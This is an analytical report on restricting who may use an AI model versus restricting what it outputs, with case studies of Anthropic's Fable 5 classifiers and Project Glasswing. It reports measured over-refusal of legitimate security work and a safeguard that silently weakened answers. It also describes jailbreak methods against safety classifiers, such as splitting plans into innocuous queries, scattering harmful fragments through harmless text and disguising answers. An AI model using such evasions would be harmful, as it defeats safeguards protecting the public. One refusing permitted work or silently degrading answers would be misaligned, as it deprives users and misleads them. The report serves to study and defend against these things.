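# Restricting who may use an AI model and restricting what it may do: two ways to govern dual-use capabilities

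## Two ways to limit a dual-use AI capability

A dual-use capability of an AI model is an ability that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same output. Examples include finding flaws in software and answering detailed questions about pathogens. Developers and governments limit these capabilities in two ways. An access restriction admits or excludes users by category, such as nationality, employer or profession. An output control limits what the model may say or do for all users. Many arrangements combine the two.

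### Why the text of a request is not enough

The request "find the vulnerability in this code" could come from a volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software and wants to repair the flaw before anyone exploits it, or from an intruder who has obtained the same code and wants to break in. The correct answer is the same for both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses almost the same example and notes that the request could be part of responsible patching or of an attack. In another post, OpenAI wrote that defensive and offensive cybersecurity work often relies on the same knowledge.

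*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests partly by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), its contribution is substantial, and if it then finds exposed targets and runs the exploit against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack. Few maintainers need a model to do that last step, so refusing it does them little harm. The plain scan is harder to judge because it is routine maintenance but can also be the first step of a break-in. Linder and colleagues hold that a model generally cannot determine a user's true intent from the request.

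Asking users to explain themselves helps less than one might hope, because any context a system infers from the conversation comes from the user, who can invent it. Linder and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to collect files with credential-like names from a company's cloud storage and then wipe the activity logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, finds the same difficulty in biology. Most people who would ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise mean no harm, but a few would use the answer as part of a plan to help a virus escape the immune system.

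### Access restriction

The bluntest way to restrict who may use a model is to exclude a whole class of users, such as everyone of a certain nationality or every company with owners in a certain country. Such a rule depends on one fact about each user and applies regardless of what the user wants to do. Admission by credential excludes everyone by default and requires proof to get in, such as an official identity document, an employer on an approved list or a professional certificate. Under case-by-case approval, somebody reviews each applicant and decides, and no single fact is enough. The reviewer can take anything into account, so a rejected applicant may never learn what counted.

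All of these depend on identity verification, the check that users are who they claim to be. Even a perfect check doesn't reveal what users intend. A passport shows its holder's nationality but not what they will do with a list of software flaws, and a security certificate is only somewhat better evidence of that. The control uses membership of a class as a proxy for intent, so its quality depends on how well membership predicts intent.

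### Output control

Developers build trained refusal into the model itself by training it further, after the main training, on examples of refusals or on pairs of answers in which people or other models have ranked the harmless one higher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, cites evidence that such training has a rather shallow effect, much of it confined to the first few words of an answer. This leaves models open to jailbreaks, which are techniques that make a model give output its safeguards should have blocked.

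A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as potentially harmful. The developer can make it stricter or looser without retraining the main model. Shah and colleagues also describe probes, which need less computation because they use the main model's internal activity. They recommend running several of these methods at once, since they tend to fail on different inputs.

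Terms of use are written rules about how people may use a model. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It forbade others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives this as an early example of enforceable rules on an AI model. OpenAI could enforce them because it ran the model on its own servers and could see how people used it.

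A provider can also monitor use and close accounts. It stores prompts and answers (data retention), looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and closes the accounts responsible. The harm may occur before an account is closed. The provider closes an account because of what the person did, not because of a class the person belongs to, so closure differs from an access restriction even though it also excludes a person.

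A developer that controls outputs can therefore use the request, the answer and perhaps the user's history, but has no reliable information about who is asking or why. A developer that restricts access knows who the user is but not what they will ask. OpenAI explained why it widened some users' access in 2026 by reasoning that risk depends on the user as well as the model.

A developer can often pursue the same aim by restricting either what a model may do or who may use it. Shevlane gives the example of a company that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses. The company could remove medical text from the training data, which would affect every user, or it could vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. He calls these software-level and procedural controls, respectively. His distinction does not quite match the one in this report, because terms of use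 are procedural but apply to every user.

### Four ways to be wrong

Each control can err in two directions:

| Control | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | A legitimate user stays outside | A malicious user gets in |
| Output control | The system blocks a benign request | The system answers a harmful request |

"Over-blocking" is the usual term for being too strict about either who may use a model or what it may do. Wybitul gives the example of an access rule that requires a certificate some countries do not issue, so competent researchers in those countries cannot qualify. Verification also has a drawback for the users it admits, because it links their names to their questions.

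Malicious users can get access without deceiving the person who checks applications. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study with funding from Google, lists seven security risks of letting outside organisations test unreleased or restricted models. Two of them are credential compromise, in which somebody else gets hold of a trusted person's login, and access persistence, in which a permission outlasts its purpose. The study covers only evaluators, but any list of approved users has the same two weaknesses.

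*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has the best numbers on how often models refuse benign requests. It uses 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts, counting vague answers that left out actionable details as refusals. The rate was 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing off weak points) and zero for log analysis. The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest.

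Campbell and colleagues also found that students who stated their authorisation were refused more often, at 21.8 per cent against 11.6 per cent. When the researchers rephrased those prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent, which is better evidence than the raw comparison that the statement itself increased refusals. Their most striking figure, a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, deserves less weight because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but complaints continued. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had met refusals when they asked its earlier GPT models dual-use questions.

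Attackers can get answers to harmful requests through jailbreaks, or by splitting a plan that any classifier would block into many small, ordinary questions. Linder and colleagues concede that their grading scheme cannot catch the second method by itself, because it grades one prompt at a time.

These errors differ in seriousness and should be weighted accordingly. Linder and colleagues point out that a model's defensive value accumulates over many users, while serious harm tends to come from a few capable attackers. A thousand maintainers losing ten minutes each may matter less than one intruder getting an answer. Campbell and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that attackers can turn to models without safeguards, so restrictions mainly hinder defenders. The importance of this concern depends on how capable those models are, which changes as models improve.

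### From staged release to structured access

Developers first faced the choice publicly in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each version before publishing the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under partnerships negotiated with OpenAI, an early form of case-by-case approval. Everyone else had to wait for each stage of the release.

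OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse over those months. It also accepted that withholding the model could not work for long, because others could reproduce it, and students did. Withholding also fails if the weights (the trained parameters) leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

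The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose the early users. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering finding.

Shevlane's structured access shifted the focus from when to publish a model to how people should interact with it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Other controls prevent users from modifying or copying it, since anyone who can retrain the model can remove the use controls. GPT-2's release did not qualify as structured access because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

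He argues for keeping the model because partial disclosure works for facts but not for practical knowledge. An institution can reveal some facts and keep others private, but with a tool there is no middle point at which users know enough for the good purposes and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it for anything.

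One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power, and the developer may have a commercial interest in its own decisions. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that publishing a model would not spread this power, because each user would be free to use the model but would have no say over how others use it. This only partly answers the objection, because although it shows that open publication would not make decisions accountable, the developer still decides alone until someone else sets the standards.

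Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, then separated elements of access that earlier writing had combined. Access groups are those given access, such as the public, auditors or a government institute. Access styles are the operations open to them, such as querying the model, inspecting its internals or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Both vary with the aspect of the model in question, which may be its outputs, weights or training data. A developer can thus let the public query a model but let only auditors inspect its internals. Groups correspond to access restriction, while styles are closer to output control, though they limit operations rather than the content of answers. Kembery and colleagues see risks in both too much access, which can let dangerous models spread beyond recall, and too little, which can prevent safety research. They acknowledge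 that hard evidence on the size of either loss is scarce.

### Google DeepMind's account of access review

In 2025, Shah and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure that developers could adopt. It begins with a policy on which uses justify a dual-use capability. Applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit protocols for risky research to a university review body. Since applicants can write anything, the developer keeps checking whether their later queries fit the statement. Shah and colleagues borrow the warning signs from banking: connections from high-risk jurisdictions, a sudden jump in activity, and a change in who owns the account. They would also have the developer test any data a customer wants to use for fine-tuning, and penalise attempts to evade the monitoring. Banks have faced similar evasion from customers who split their transactions to stay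 below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

An AI developer can review the user as well as the use. This review is based on the "know your customer" duty, which requires banks to form a reasonable belief about each customer's identity. A developer could ask for government identification, check lists of known terrorists and read the applicant's past queries. Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel, since US guidance recommends that they both screen the order and confirm that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

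The developer must then decide what approval gives access to. Putting a whole model behind an approval process also keeps people from its harmless abilities. Shah and colleagues describe two narrower arrangements. In one, everybody uses the same model, and the system checks permission only when a request involves the dual-use capability. Wybitul similarly proposes asking for credentials when an answer is sensitive. In the other, the developer offers two versions of the model, and only approved users get the one with the dual-use capability. In both arrangements, the output control determines when the access restriction applies, so if a classifier mislabels a request, the user will be asked for credentials when they should not need them, or not asked when they should be.

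### Questions to put to each case

A control may restrict who can use a model, what the model can do, or both, and its official description can be misleading about which. For example, a filter that blocks security questions from the public but not from staff of approved companies restricts both outputs and access. An independent researcher would be blocked because they asked a security question and don't work for an approved company.

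A company that reports how many attacks its classifier stopped has counted its successes but none of the four errors. Campbell and colleagues could measure over-blocking because they knew that every request in their data was legitimate. Without such data, people who are denied access or whose requests are refused often go uncounted, and a low number of complaints may mean only that people went elsewhere.

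Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening access to a model, withdrawing access, or not releasing the model at all. Published criteria let people who lose access contest the decision by showing that it broke a rule, whereas under case-by-case approval without stated criteria they can only ask for a different decision. Kembery and colleagues also ask governments to consider helping people who lose access they relied on.

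## Claude Fable 5: a public model with cyber and biology requests blocked

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only selected partners that defend important software could use it. Fable 5 was the first public model in Anthropic's most capable tier, Mythos. The company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

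Anthropic thus used output control for the public and access restriction for its partners. The two versions differ greatly in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both. Researchers asked the unfiltered model to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. It succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the latest model in Anthropic's next tier down, succeeded in 8.8 per cent.

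The biology evidence is more limited. Six teams used the model to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, but Anthropic concluded that the unfiltered model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### What happens to a request

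Both versions were trained in the same way to refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with single harmful prompts in seven languages, about 97 per cent of its responses were harmless. Jailbreaks can get around this training, so Fable 5 also has safeguard classifiers.

The cyber classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe scores every exchange for likely harm by applying a simple formula to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If the score is high, a separately trained language model also scores the exchange, and the system blocks it if the combined score is too high. Most exchanges never reach the second stage, which reduces the computation needed.

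To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variants that imitate jailbreaks. It then had automated attackers look for gaps and trained on what they found. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal labeled with a category of reason, and can choose to have a weaker model answer automatically. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. It makes a wrong block less disruptive, since the user usually still gets an answer, and it limits anyone who triggers the filter to the help Opus 4.8 already offered.

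A block can come late in a long task. ExploitBench tests how far models can get in exploiting flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on it, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model had done some of the work by then, although the test does not show how much would have been useful to an attacker.

Attackers can split a plan into requests that each look ordinary, so Anthropic also checks past traffic for patterns of misuse. To make this possible, it required all traffic on both versions to be kept for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

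Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a consultancy's advice to business customers, warned that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". Anthropic later softened the rule for Fable 5.1, the successor it released in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that eligible customers can use the model with no retention until a new system is ready. That system will keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until then, Anthropic presumably has less to analyse if one of these customers misuses the model.

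### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why by placing requests on a spectrum from plainly benign to plainly harmful. Ordinary programming is at the benign end, building a chain of exploits is at the harmful end, and finding vulnerabilities is in the middle because both defenders and attackers do it. Anthropic starts blocking among requests that are probably benign, because if it started where the ambiguous requests begin, any mistake by the classifier would let through something that might be harmful. It calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

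The margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks, many of which unblock only one specific behaviour. If the classifier blocked only harmful requests, any jailbreak that worked would produce something harmful. With a wide margin, a weak jailbreak may only produce a probably harmless answer that the classifier had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A stronger technique may cross the whole margin and unblock one dangerous behaviour, which makes it a narrow harmful jailbreak. The margin does little against a universal jailbreak, which unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour.

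On 30 June, Anthropic judged every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor, including one that had led to a US government order earlier that month. This judgement depends on where Anthropic draws the line between probably benign and harmful, and someone who draws it elsewhere could call the same jailbreak serious. A single line is also a simplification, because the danger of finding a given flaw depends on who runs the software and how quickly they can repair it, information the classifier usually lacks.

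### Evidence from earlier classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind these filters, which was developed at Anthropic. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions and answers in each category. The developers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and turning them into jailbreak attempts, then train the classifiers on the results. To change the rules, they edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

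Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

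Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs answers to nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is about 0.6 per cent. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, so it is more useful for explaining the aim of the defence than for measuring the risk.

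The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a commercial product. The researchers then trained a more permissive version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations, and it needed 23.7 per cent more computing. Fewer than 5 per cent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded against it, compared with 86 per cent against trained refusal alone. The paper's summary reports the 0.38 points alongside the 3,000 hours of attacks by paid participants, but those attacks were on the prototype.

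Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then attacked the older design further and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful question through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question.

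To remedy this, they used a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a first stage that uses little computation and later replaced that stage with a probe. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe takes about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

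The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, and a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also trained the probe mainly on the passages where it gave the highest harm scores, so that it could score a harmless opening as harmless. To test each design, they paid people to attack it with eight questions about the same kinds of weapon.

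| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 per cent |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 per cent |
| Cheap first stage, stronger second stage | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 per cent |

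A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design and found no universal jailbreak.

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small: one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 could easily reflect the same underlying rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but most of that difference does not come from the new design, since they measured the older design at 0.073 per cent. Experts working outside the bug bounty, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

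Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this kind to a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A non-expert may be unable to tell which answers the attack has made wrong. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

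These refusal rates are all averages over every kind of conversation, and most have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues reported a more noticeable rise in wrong refusals on chemistry questions, so the averages are a poor guide to how often a working chemist would be wrongly refused.

### Outside tests of Fable 5

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber classifiers on this work but aimed them at a much wider range of requests, so it needed new tests. It said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not expect them to be perfectly robust.

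The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to jailbreak the final version. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one. The institute described these as interim results from a compressed testing period and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models. Fable 5 therefore met Anthropic's expectation on long tasks for as long as the test lasted, but fell short of it on single questions.

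Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with the institute's result because Anthropic could have prepared for the partner's methods, while the institute's experts developed their own.

The largest test was a public bug bounty on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but found two that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic points out that participants in both competitions were unable to automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation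 after a block, both of which real attackers could attempt.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could backtrack, completed 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with Opus 4.7. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, exploited a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, but spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version. Two other firms failed to complete any of the tasks they attempted. One of them, ALICE, also found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

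These results support Anthropic's claim that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, at least for long tasks. But Anthropic chose most of the testers and published the results itself, though it reproduced the institute's findings in the institute's own words. The tests also focused on harmful requests that got through. ALICE came closest to examining whether Fable 5 blocked legitimate work, and none of the published outside results includes a rate for this error.

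### Over-blocking and the revisions

Users found that error quickly. *Grounded*, AI Central's newsletter account of the launch week, mentions a report in The Register, a technology news site, that Fable 5 refused innocuous prompts outright. Anthropic had already written in the *System Card* that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

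The scale of the problem is hard to establish. Forrester repeats Anthropic's figure that fallbacks occur in under 5 per cent of sessions, but this includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones. The *System Card* reports a refusal rate of 0.01 per cent on sensitive but harmless prompts. Anthropic ran that test with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, and counted prompts the system declined to engage with. A harmless question that Opus answered would presumably have counted as a success, even though the user did not get the model they had chosen.

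The restrictions affected biologists most. The *System Card* says in one place that the new biology classifiers restrict "frontier research capabilities", which suggests a narrow block, and elsewhere that they react to topics related to biology and chemistry. The broader description was the accurate one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, confirmed that Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

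Anthropic gave two reasons for the broad biology block. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, scientists who make live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom. A precise classifier also takes time to build. Anthropic argued that its real alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. If so, the block let programmers use the model sooner, and biologists lost little because they could still use Opus 4.8. The argument justifies a broad block as a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer the block stays in place.

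The block lasted nearly two months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent, which The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported as a cut in blocked questions. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic says only that it checked the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

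Patients can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, and students can ask about cell biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision helped people who ask everyday questions far more than researchers, who have the most to gain from a model that can outperform experts on some biological tasks.

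In response to the June jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier that also flagged more routine coding and debugging. In September it released Fable 5.1, whose cyber safeguards Anthropic says produce 60 per cent fewer false positives. Part of this reduction comes from a change in the rules. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but still may not write exploits for them. Fable 5 had blocked such searches as ambiguous. The change helps maintainers, but it means the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier has become.

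### The restriction users could not see

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave users no notice when it was applied. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original *System Card* passage describing it. The safeguard covered requests to help build frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them or on designing specialised chips. Fable 5, rather than another model, would answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small piece of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

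A paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document disclosed the restriction, but Anthropic did not tell users when it was applied to their conversations. An engineer who received a poor answer could not know whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. This is worse than a refusal, because the engineer might build on the bad answer instead of looking elsewhere. Researchers comparing models would also have measured the safeguard's effects without realising it.

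Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. According to AI Central, Nathan Lambert of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Fortune reported accusations of secret sabotage. Within two days, Anthropic apologised, called the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make every fallback visible.

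Anthropic's documents support most of this account. The *System Card*'s list of changes for 11 June records that requests of this kind now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. But AI Central wrongly lists distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) among the things Anthropic restricted in secret. The original passage states that the safeguards against distillation were visible from the start.

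Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It argues on safety grounds that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who are building equally risky systems without equal safeguards. But those developers are also Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the *System Card* calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". An outsider cannot tell how much of the decision was about safety and how much about business, and Anthropic may also find the two hard to separate.

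### Who writes the rule

Fable 5 applies the same rules to every user without checking nationality or employer, so a famous laboratory gets the same block as an anonymous beginner. The rules still affect some users more than others. A ban on virology questions removes most of the model's value for a virologist but makes no difference to a novelist. The selected partners who use Mythos 5 do not face the cyber blocks, so what a security researcher can do with Anthropic's models depends partly on whether Anthropic has chosen their organisation.

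Anthropic wrote the constitution, set the width of the margin, decided which errors were acceptable and judged whether the result was good enough to sell. It asked outsiders for advice but did not have to follow it. The company has called for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Until such rules exist, users can only try to persuade Anthropic. Neither of its posts on revising the safeguards describes a way to appeal an individual block, though the August post invites feedback.

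Persuasion worked fastest on the hidden restriction, but only because somebody had read page 13. There is some case for secrecy, because attackers learn from each visible block that an attempt has failed and that they should change something. Sharma and colleagues made their own test harder for the defense to pass by telling participants which answers had succeeded. Anthropic accepted this drawback for cyber and biology, where the potential harm is greatest, so it is difficult to argue that secrecy was essential for requests about building language models.

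Visible blocks also let users gather their own evidence. A company that connects its software to Fable 5 receives a category with each refusal, so it can count the blocks, check how many were mistaken and cite those figures in a complaint. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this for the hidden restriction, and the only figure for its reach was Anthropic's own estimate.

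## Project Glasswing: a stronger model for selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, before Fable 5's filters existed, Anthropic withheld an earlier model of the same tier, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and announced on 2 June that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, would join. Members were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model that could find the same flaws.

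Anthropic explained in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that a wide release would need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to develop these safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. The access restriction was therefore a substitute for an output control that Anthropic had not yet built.

### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux,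 the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

A company picks its best examples, so independent tests are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

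These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's strongest public model, averaged 16.

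The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but that the test could not show how it would perform against a well-defended one. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site.

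In later tests, the AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten, matching Mythos Preview's first result. Another company's model had therefore come close to the newer version, and with only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be luck.

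Some observers doubted that Mythos Preview had ever been far ahead of publicly available models. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. Still, it suggests that withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers less capability than the published examples implied.

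### How Anthropic chose the members

At launch Anthropic named eleven partners besides itself, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It did not name the over 40 other organisations, describing them only as building or maintaining critical software infrastructure. Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

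The June announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), came closer to stating a criterion for selecting members. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

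Anthropic did not publish those requirements or explain how it reached the 100 million estimate. Since the figure applied only to "most" members, some must have qualified on other grounds. The announcement did not name the new members or say how others could apply or appeal. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports, citing sources, that the security and data companies Netskope and Rubrik had joined. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also joined.

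An organisation outside the programme therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had judged it too unimportant, judged it too insecure, or never considered it. To prevent this kind of uncertainty, Kembery and colleagues proposed that developers publish their criteria for widening access. Keeping members' names private makes sense for security, because attackers could use the list to decide where to steal access, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria. By August Anthropic was adding members in collaboration with the US government, so outside organisations had to persuade both.

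### What the members found

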